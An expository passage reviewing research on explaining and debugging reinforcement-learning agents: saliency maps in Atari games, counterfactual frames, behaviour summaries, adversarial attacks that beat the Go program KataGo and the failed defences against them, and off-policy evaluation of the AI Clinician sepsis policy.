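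Huber and colleagues found independent evidence for this criticism. They replaced the weights in the network's output layer with random numbers, which should change any map that reflects how the agent chooses its actions, but Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them hardly helped. Scoring each region only by its effect on the chosen action made the maps far more sensitive to the weights.

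Puri and colleagues also gave chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. SARFA evidently highlighted more useful pieces, but a map can help a player find a good move without accurately explaining why a program chose it. SARFA still relies on altered inputs, so claims based on its maps also need to be tested in the game.

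### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Later work on Pong shows how a reasonable-looking saliency map can mislead. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined an agent built so that people could follow its decisions. The agent seemed to steer by the vertical positions of the two paddles rather than the ball. Maps for ordinary neural-network agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that those agents were playing for the right reasons. But their performance dropped when the opponent was invisible but still playing.

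Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain why the shortcut works. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball with its paddle, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. To break this link, they altered the game's memory so that the opponent stood still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. This should make the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

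Blüml and colleagues made more than 224 such variations across over 33 games. Every type of agent they tested scored lower on average on the altered games, though one type, IMPALA, stayed above the expert human level. The 128 people they compared with the agents adapted much better. They say that altering the environment is the only way to expose these shortcuts explicitly. The Pong example doesn't fully support this, because inspecting the readable agent had already suggested what to alter.

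### Maps that predicted which agents would fail

The strongest recent evidence in favour of saliency comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up each object's saliency over 50 pictures, instead of interpreting single pictures, and tracked the totals throughout training. They compared ten agents for each of four training algorithms.

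In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in saliency also appeared with three other ways of calculating the maps.

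QR-DQN agents had scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents on the normal game, so the saliency totals revealed a weakness that the scores did not. This is much better evidence than a plausible interpretation of a single saliency map, because a separate test that could have contradicted the totals found a matching difference in behaviour. However, the comparison covered only four algorithms in one game, and changing the colour shows that the agents depended on how the bricks looked but does not show what they used the bricks for.

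Beylier and colleagues' conclusions are weaker for a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied less on seeing the buttons than agents trained with moving ones, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. They do not report testing this directly by moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones. The method requires people to label the objects beforehand, and it can miss relations such as distance or speed.

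Maier and colleagues are trying to provide a complicated system whose workings are fully known, which all these studies lack. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can trace how a change in its program or memory affects each pixel. On 64 games, the rebuilt console's memory and screen output exactly matched those of an established emulator. So far, they have shown only that gradient-based explanation methods can run on it, using the path from the joystick to the screen as an example. A method that explained the console correctly might still fail on a trained agent, whose inner workings nobody designed.

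## Whether viewers can spot a flawed Space Invaders agent

The people who decide whether to deploy an agent often did not build it. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether people without expertise in machine learning could tell a flawed agent from a sound one. Their agents played Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind three barriers and shoots at approaching aliens.

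The researchers created the flawed agent by masking the part of the screen that showed its own ship. They chose this flaw after trying others. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets mostly hid under the barriers, so viewers could easily tell something was wrong. Hiding the barriers had no effect, since the agent learned where they were. The agent that could not see its ship took longer to train but reached nearly the same average score as the normal agent, and people could not identify it by watching it play. A developer who checked only scores and recordings would have had no reason to reject it.

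### Drawing a frame in which the agent acts differently

A counterfactual state is a game frame altered so that the agent would choose a different action. If the agent moves left in the original frame and would move right in the altered one, the differences between the frames suggest what the choice depends on.

To produce such a frame, Olson and colleagues started from the agent's internal state, the 256 numbers from which its last layer calculates the action probabilities. They trained a separate network to compress these numbers into 128 and restore them, so that a small change to the compressed version would still give a plausible internal state. They then searched for the compressed state z that minimises

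‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(z)),

where z₀ is the compressed version of the agent's actual state and p(z) is the probability of the alternative action in state z. The squared distance keeps the change small, while the logarithm falls as the alternative action becomes more likely. If p(z) rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the logarithm falls from −0.11 to −2.30, so the change is worth making if it adds less than about 2.2 to the squared distance.

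This search produces a new set of action probabilities. A network called the generator then draws a picture from those probabilities and a short numerical description of the original frame. Training penalized descriptions from which another network could predict the agent's action probabilities, so the generator had to get anything related to the action from the probabilities it was given. Given altered probabilities, it redraws the parts of the frame that go with the new action.

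The flawed agent's ship stayed in the same place in every altered frame. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) supports this result. It compares Olson and colleagues' frames with those from a different generator, and both methods sometimes altered the sound agent's ship but not the flawed agent's.

The frames are still only a network's prediction of what the screen would show when the agent chooses a different action. In the submarine game Seaquest, one generated frame showed two submarines, which never happens in the game. A developer could feed a generated frame back to the agent to check whether it chooses the other action.

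For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues also doubled the weight on keeping action information out of the description, from 50 to 100, so that its frames would change visibly. They chose this weight knowing which agent was flawed, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar agent would have to choose it without that knowledge. The higher weight can't easily explain why the ship stayed still, since it makes frames change more.

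### From 57% to 90%

Sixty people took part in two groups of 30. They played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then examined 20 frames, ten from each agent, beside altered versions with the differences highlighted. For each frame, they noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they each saw a chart totaling their own answers and said again which agent they thought was faulty.

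One group saw generated frames, and the other saw the closest match from 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had chosen a different action.

| Answer | Generated frames: before | After | Recorded frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Chose the sound agent | 10 (33%) | 2 (7%) | 9 (30%) | 9 (30%) |
| Could not tell | 3 (10%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (7%) | 7 (23%) |
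| Identified the exact fault | 0 | 60% | 0 | 17% |

The rise from 57% to 90% is large, and the results for recorded frames suggest that it didn't come just from extra time on the question. The fall from 63% to 47% with recorded frames could be due to chance. One passage in the paper claims that both kinds of frame significantly improved identification, but the counts for recorded frames contradict it. With recorded frames, 17% of viewers identified the exact fault, little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

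The recorded frames were realistic, but many differed from the original in irrelevant ways. In one, the flawed agent's ship had moved, which hid the fault viewers were looking for. The generated frames were more useful because they changed less of the original, though they looked less realistic. A separate group of 30 people rated their realism at an average of 4.00 out of 6, compared with 4.97 for real frames.

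The task was easier than deciding whether to accept an agent for use. Participants knew that one of the two agents had a fault, and they chose its cause from a list of four objects. No participant judged a pair of sound agents, so the study can't show how often people would find a fault that wasn't there. The study also tested only one fault in one game.

### Choosing the moments to show

Altered frames concern single decisions. Behaviour summaries instead show short recordings of the agent, and their designers have to decide which moments deserve a viewer's limited time. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks the states s with the highest importance score,

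I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a. Suppose a driving agent behind a slow lorry expects a return of 20 if it brakes and 2 if it accelerates. The importance is 18. On an empty road, where it expects 20 and 19, the importance is 1. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the resulting summary as a fixed number of clips, each covering several consecutive states.

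This score can miss a fault because it depends on the agent's own estimates. If the driving agent had never learned that hitting a lorry was bad, it might estimate 20 for either action. The importance would then be 0, and the summary would probably leave out the moment a viewer most needed to see.

Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio used a wider range of criteria in 2020, including how often a situation occurs and how uncertain the agent is. They built agents with deliberate deficits for Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and asked people to identify each agent's abilities and limitations from visual summaries. This task was closer to debugging than an opinion survey would have been.

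Someone comparing two agents can also look for the states where they would act differently. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) found that people were better at identifying the better agent from summaries of these disagreements than from separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The method would suit a developer deciding whether to replace an agent with a new version, but it would not reveal a fault that both versions share.

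Even a well-chosen clip leaves viewers to work out what the agent does in situations it doesn't show. Some may infer a goal and reason from it, while others may expect the agent to repeat what it did in a similar situation. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that summaries can work better when they match viewers' reasoning.

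### Predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar room

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether watching clips of an agent helps people predict what it will do after a distribution shift. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small world of four rooms. It usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained and usually failed when it started in the test room. Participants watched ten clips, then saw the agent in the test room and chose which of three continuations was its own. In one of the two false continuations, the agent always reached the goal.

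One group saw random clips, and another saw "critical" clips of moments when the agent was most certain what to do. Both sets of clips began in the training room and never reached the test room. The remaining group saw clips in which a separate program steered the agent to an unusual but reachable place before the agent took over.

With ten people in each group, participants chose correctly 4% of the time after random clips, 14.6% after critical clips and 36.4% after clips from unusual places. Guessing would have been right 33.3% of the time, so the clips from unusual places helped very little, and the other clips seem to have misled people. Viewers had watched an agent succeed, so they probably chose the continuation in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Although the clips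 were genuine recordings, they gave viewers too much confidence in the agent.

In another task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from each of several starting points. Accuracy was 63.2% with random clips, 64.1% with critical clips and 69.0% with clips from unusual places, but the differences were not statistically significant. The agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%.

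The participants were online workers with little time to study the agent, and the samples were small. A developer might do better. But the study also benefited from a hand-written exploration program that could reach every part of the world, and such a program would be hard to write for a complex environment.

### Letting viewers ask for a clip

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose what to watch. In its simulated highway, a viewer uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, a viewer could ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4 and stays behind a car throughout. The system translates the request into a logical formula and searches its library of recordings for clips that satisfy it. The menus allow 30,000 different queries.

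Forty people tried the system after about ten minutes of training, and the researchers excluded two who had finished suspiciously fast. On four of the six questions that asked people to match queries to clips or descriptions, about 90% of the remaining 38 answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

Amitai and colleagues report that, in a further study, people with some knowledge of AI were better at debugging an agent with ASQ-IT than with HIGHLIGHTS, and that they formed and tested their own explanations of the agent's behaviour. A viewer still has to suspect something before knowing what to ask for. ASQ-IT also searches only existing recordings, so it could not have shown Frost and colleagues' participants the test room unless the agent had already been recorded there.

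### Liking an explanation, predicting an action and finding a fault

These studies variously measure whether viewers like an explanation, can predict the agent's next action from it, or can use it to find a fault. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. In Olson and colleagues' study, every participant said the explanations were useful, including the group whose answers did not improve.

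*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring what people can do with an explanation. Its measures for debugging include how well people predict the agent's next action, next sub-goal or overall goal, how well they identify what change would make it act differently, and how long they take to answer. Predicting the next action is easy to score but may not help much with an agent that takes thousands of actions. Olson and colleagues avoided this measure because successful game-playing agents can act in unintuitive ways, and they cite an earlier study in which people given explanations sometimes did worse than random guessing at predicting actions.

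*From Actions to Words* (2025) measures opinion and performance separately. Participants first rate summaries of an agent, then match a summary to one of three videos of different agents. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared opinion with performance for four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people each answered 16 questions about which goal an agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

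| What participants saw | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The description of the next action shows most clearly why these outcomes need separate measures. The explanation stated the action, so participants didn't have to predict it, and they rated their understanding almost as highly as with the video. But they identified the goal only slightly more often than chance. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and about 28% of those were correct.

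The reward forecast got the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy. Much of its advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. Participants identified that agent's goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three agents.

The closest thing to a flawed agent in this study is one that tries to die. Participants who watched the videos identified its goal correctly in only 45 of about 100 answers, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. When participants saw saliency maps, made with the SARFA method that had helped people solve chess puzzles, their most common answer was that the agent was eating dots.

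Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions confusing and that the agents sometimes played poorly even at their own goals. Both problems could have lowered accuracy, but neither explains why participants' confidence was such a poor guide to their accuracy. The videos were an exception, as more confident answers were generally more accurate. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies with different explanations and tasks also found poor performance alongside high confidence.

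Few studies directly measure fault-finding. Rachum and colleagues reviewed this work in 2026 and found that none of the studies closest to theirs had compared explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. Their proposed benchmark for coding agents is meant to fill this gap.

### Explanations that win trust for the wrong model

The clearest evidence that an explanation can create unjustified trust comes from a study of a classifier, which makes one prediction per case instead of acting over time. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms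 and missed court dates.

They also wrote three sets of rules that imitated the model, each agreeing with it in more than 97% of cases. They could do this without race or gender because other facts about the defendants were correlated with them. Forty-one of the students saw either the real model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What students saw | Would trust the model |
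|---|---|
| The real model | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| Imitation with only the two preferred facts | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences were very large. All the students judged the same model, and they had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. All three sets of rules imitated the model with almost the same accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the difference in trust.

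The experiment does not show how often this substitution happens with agents, but it is possible. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so rules that mention only the ball could imitate an agent that watches the paddle. A viewer would probably find those rules reassuring. They would stop matching the agent's behavior if the opponent stood still, so a developer could expose the mismatch by changing the game.

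Allowing people to question an explanation may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish the effect. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2024 study of decision support by Le and others, in which people weighed evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of receiving a recommendation. Their trust became better calibrated, but the effects on decision accuracy were mixed.

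## A hidden weakness in the Go program KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, when researchers began training opponents to beat it. One of these opponents won about 97% of its games against KataGo, even though a human novice could beat that opponent.

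### Learning from its own games

KataGo learns only by playing against itself, as Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to explore continuations before each move. Training shifts the probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and the estimate towards the game's result. *Beyond the Board* (2024) defines the visit count as the number of moves the search evaluates. More visits make KataGo stronger.

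After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. By 2022, KataGo had trained on about 57 million games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated its rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. A player with that lead should win about 98% of games.

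KataGo's training through self-play also gave reason to expect few weaknesses. If a program discovers a way to beat itself, further training should teach it the defence. An idealised form of self-play even converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program against a frozen copy of it. The adversary has its own network and tree search. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a move from the resulting probabilities. It therefore plans against the moves KataGo is likely to make, which may not be the best ones.

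The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They switched to stronger versions and deeper searches as the adversary's win rate rose. They needed what they call gray-box access, which means they could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access.

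The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, territory containing enemy stones does not count. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but rarely once KataGo searched even a little.

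The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the training against this repaired version and got a different adversary, which uses what they call the cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to build a group that loops round and joins up with itself, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These are its results against KataGo without the ban on passing:

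| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. A single move at that setting takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

Deeper search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier adversary, and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary trained against deeper searches set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games against that adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

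### A weak player with a winning strategy

Over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the adversary ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice level. It falls far behind early and wins only if KataGo fails to save the ring, which a human player would normally save. Ratings assume that a player who beats a champion will also beat the people the champion beats, so they cannot represent a novice-level player that beats KataGo.

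Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes him as a sixth-dan amateur when he was active, meaning he was a very strong player but not a professional. He would build a small group and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. He would then surround the ring from outside, while holding enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring would decide the game.

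Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The weakness was not unique to KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another strong program, the same way, and the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either.

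### What play, search and inspection each found

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. KataGo's record in ordinary games did not show how badly it could fail against an opponent who was deliberately trying to make it fail.

Some people had already noticed part of the problem. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, recalls testing other programs a couple of years earlier and finding that they had a lot of trouble with ring-shaped groups. The adversarial search showed that an opponent could produce such a group in almost every game and win with it.

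KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a losing game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on this estimate would usually have given a warning too late.

After finding the attack, Wang and colleagues examined the network by comparing positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. In one pair, the change did not affect which groups could survive or which move was best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgement.

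In layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions. When the researchers moved a stone near a ring that was already broken, the channels showed no unusual change. These comparisons link the channels to the fault, but the researchers did not test whether altering them improved KataGo's judgement, as others had done with the saw feature in CoinRun. They also say the root cause may lie in an earlier layer.

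lightvector's explanation is that the network learns to count a group's liberties by following its stones in every direction until they end. In a ring they never end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring has 5 liberties and the count goes round three times, the network treats it as having 15 and judges it safe. The method works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, so self-play gives the network little reason to learn a better one.

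This explanation fits the failures well, but lightvector calls it an oversimplification, and the researchers who studied KataGo's activity did not trace any such count. They also chose the positions they studied after learning that rings mattered. An inspector who looked only at ordinary games would have seen few rings and had little reason to compare them with broken rings.

### Three attempts at a defence

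In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-picked ring positions. The original adversary soon lost all 400 games against a new version that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after KataGo had trained on such positions for much longer, and also tested two others. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

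The researchers trained new adversaries against each defence. The 27% result below, for one of them at a higher visit count, comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
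| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates show that every defence failed against at least one new attack at a setting where the program was very strong. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers spent different amounts of computing power on the attacks.

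In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a situation where it would normally recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. By the end, KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and the separately trained attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But the adversary from the final round, trained with 26% as much computing power as KataGo's training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, but what KataGo learned about one kind of ring did not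 carry over reliably to the next.

The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution. KataGo may still be counting liberties repeatedly, since a transformer could learn the same faulty method. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that plays as it does. But a shortage of rings in training can't be the whole explanation, because in the nine-round defence KataGo played 18% of its training games against an adversary that built them.

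*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The network substantially reduced the original cyclic adversary's success rate from an average of 70.44%. This improvement is useful, but Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack. Resisting an adversary that trains against the new network is a harder test.

### Why a known fault was hard to repair

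A fault is usually much easier to debug once a developer can reproduce it. KataGo's developers could reproduce this failure on demand, they had the code and the weights, and a person could explain to a novice how to avoid it. They still could not remove it, because they had no direct way to put that explanation into the network. They could only add training examples and hope the network would learn the general rule.

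Repairs worked better when someone could write the missing knowledge as ordinary code. KataGo once had trouble with ladders, long chases that can run across the board, and its developer fixed this by adding a separate program to solve them. The ban on early passing also stopped the attack it targeted, but it created a new fault. Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. In one example, KataGo was ahead by 8.5 points and needed only to pass. The ban forced it to play in the standoff, which would make it lose by 25.5 points.

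Testing a repair properly requires a new search for failures. A developer who tested the December 2022 repair by rerunning the original attack would have seen KataGo win 400 games out of 400 and might have considered the fault fixed. A new search can take much more computing power than the repair. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

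Tseng and colleagues suggest using faster methods of attack, so that a program can train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations that defeat an agent and does not need to train an opponent to find them. Another suggestion is to keep updating a program while it is in use, so that an attacker has no fixed target.

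### Settings without an opponent

The 97% win rate does not estimate how often KataGo would fail in ordinary use. Suppose KataGo loses one ordinary game in 10,000 because of a ring. Someone who uses it for practice could play for years without noticing the weakness, while the adversary exploits it in nearly every game. If nobody is trying to cause a failure, the developer needs to know how often the dangerous situation arises by itself and how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

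Like KataGo, a network deployed where it has no opponent can be excellent in familiar situations and badly wrong, with high confidence, in a rare one. A change in the environment could make that situation common without anyone intending it. Some settings that seem to have no opponent also include people who would gain from a failure, such as traders dealing with an automated trading system.

Developers can use adversarial search even when a system faces only random errors, not an attacker. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. An agent trained to make the network fail succeeded in 91.2% of attempts. After the network was trained on such attacks, the same agent succeeded in 16.2%, and the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%.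 A newly trained agent then found a different weak point.

The network's developers would have to decide whether protection against these failures is worth losing 1.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. A high attack success rate isn't enough to decide this, because physical noise isn't aimed at the network's weak points. In Go, the adversary reaches every position through legal moves, so each failure it finds can happen in a real game. In other settings, a search may find situations that would never occur in practice, so developers have to estimate how likely each one is before giving up performance to prevent it.

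## Checking a learned treatment policy for sepsis

Developers can't test a treatment policy for critically ill patients by letting it fail thousands of times, as they can with a Go program, because its mistakes could hurt patients. They have to judge it mainly from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In septic shock, fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40% and notes that doctors still debate how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

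In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors.

### From patient records to a table of doses

The researchers used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and trained on 80% of them. They split each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They then used k-means clustering to sort the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, which are the policy's states. A new patient belongs to the group whose average measurements are closest to the patient's own.

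Fluid and vasopressor each have five dose levels. The lowest is no dose, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. Combining the levels of the two treatments gives 25 possible actions.

The researchers then counted what happened after each action in each state. If 100 patients in one state received the same doses and 60 were in a particular other state four hours later, the probability of that move was set to 0.6. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times. A patient record that ended in survival earned a reward of 100, and one that ended in death earned −100. The researchers then used a standard algorithm, with these probabilities and a discount factor of 0.99, to find the action with the highest expected return in each state.

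Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

If a share m of patients die, the value is about 100 − 200m before discounting. A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% would die, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The researchers report that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had all failed, so an estimate that better doses of existing treatments would halve it needs very strong evidence.

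### What the table tells a doctor

The finished policy is a list of 750 states with one action beside each, and anyone with the code can print it. A doctor who looks up a patient might read "state 517, action 8", which gives the recommended action but not the reason for it.

The doctor could also look up the average measurements for state 517, but k-means groups patients by overall similarity rather than by how much treatment they need. Two patients in the same state may differ in the measurement that matters most to the doctor. The state also describes only the current block, so a patient whose blood pressure is falling may get the same recommendation as one who is recovering.

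Each recommendation in the table comes from counts of real patients, so a developer can also find out who those patients were, what treatment they received and how many survived. Developers have no comparable way to trace a neural network's output back to its training data.

The states depend partly on chance, because k-means starts from random positions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three members of the AI Clinician team, measured this effect on a similar sepsis policy trained on the Boston data. They repeated the clustering four times with 100 clusters and different starting positions, and the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Policies with 200 clusters agreed with it on 14%. A doctor might find a convincing reason for a recommendation that would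 not appear if somebody ran the same program again.

By examining recommendations, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the algorithm had poor results for treatment and hardly any results for doing nothing. It therefore rated the rarely tried option as potentially better. A doctor can see at once that this advice makes little sense, but the score would not have revealed the problem.

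In another case, the researchers found that a policy that controlled only intubation (putting a tube into the airway) recommended it much more often than doctors did. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers retrained the policy with fluids and vasopressors as further options.

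### Estimating results from other doctors' decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data that a different policy produced, in this case the doctors' decisions. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. The weight for patient n is

wₙ = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_e is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at step t, and π_b is the probability that doctors would choose it. The product covers every step of the patient's stay. The estimated value of the policy is

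V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ,

where N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the return for patient n.

Suppose the new policy always recommends a single action, and doctors choose that action with probability 0.3 at each of 10 steps. The probability that a patient's treatment matches the policy at all 10 steps is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Each matching patient gets a weight of about 169,000, and everyone else gets zero. Among 79,073 patients, the expected number of matches is about 0.5. If one patient matches and survives, the estimate is 169,000 × 100 ÷ 79,073, or about 214, which is more than twice the highest possible value of 100. If nobody matches, the estimate is 0.

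Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but doesn't add evidence. With one matching patient, the estimate is close to 100 if that patient lives and −100 if they die.

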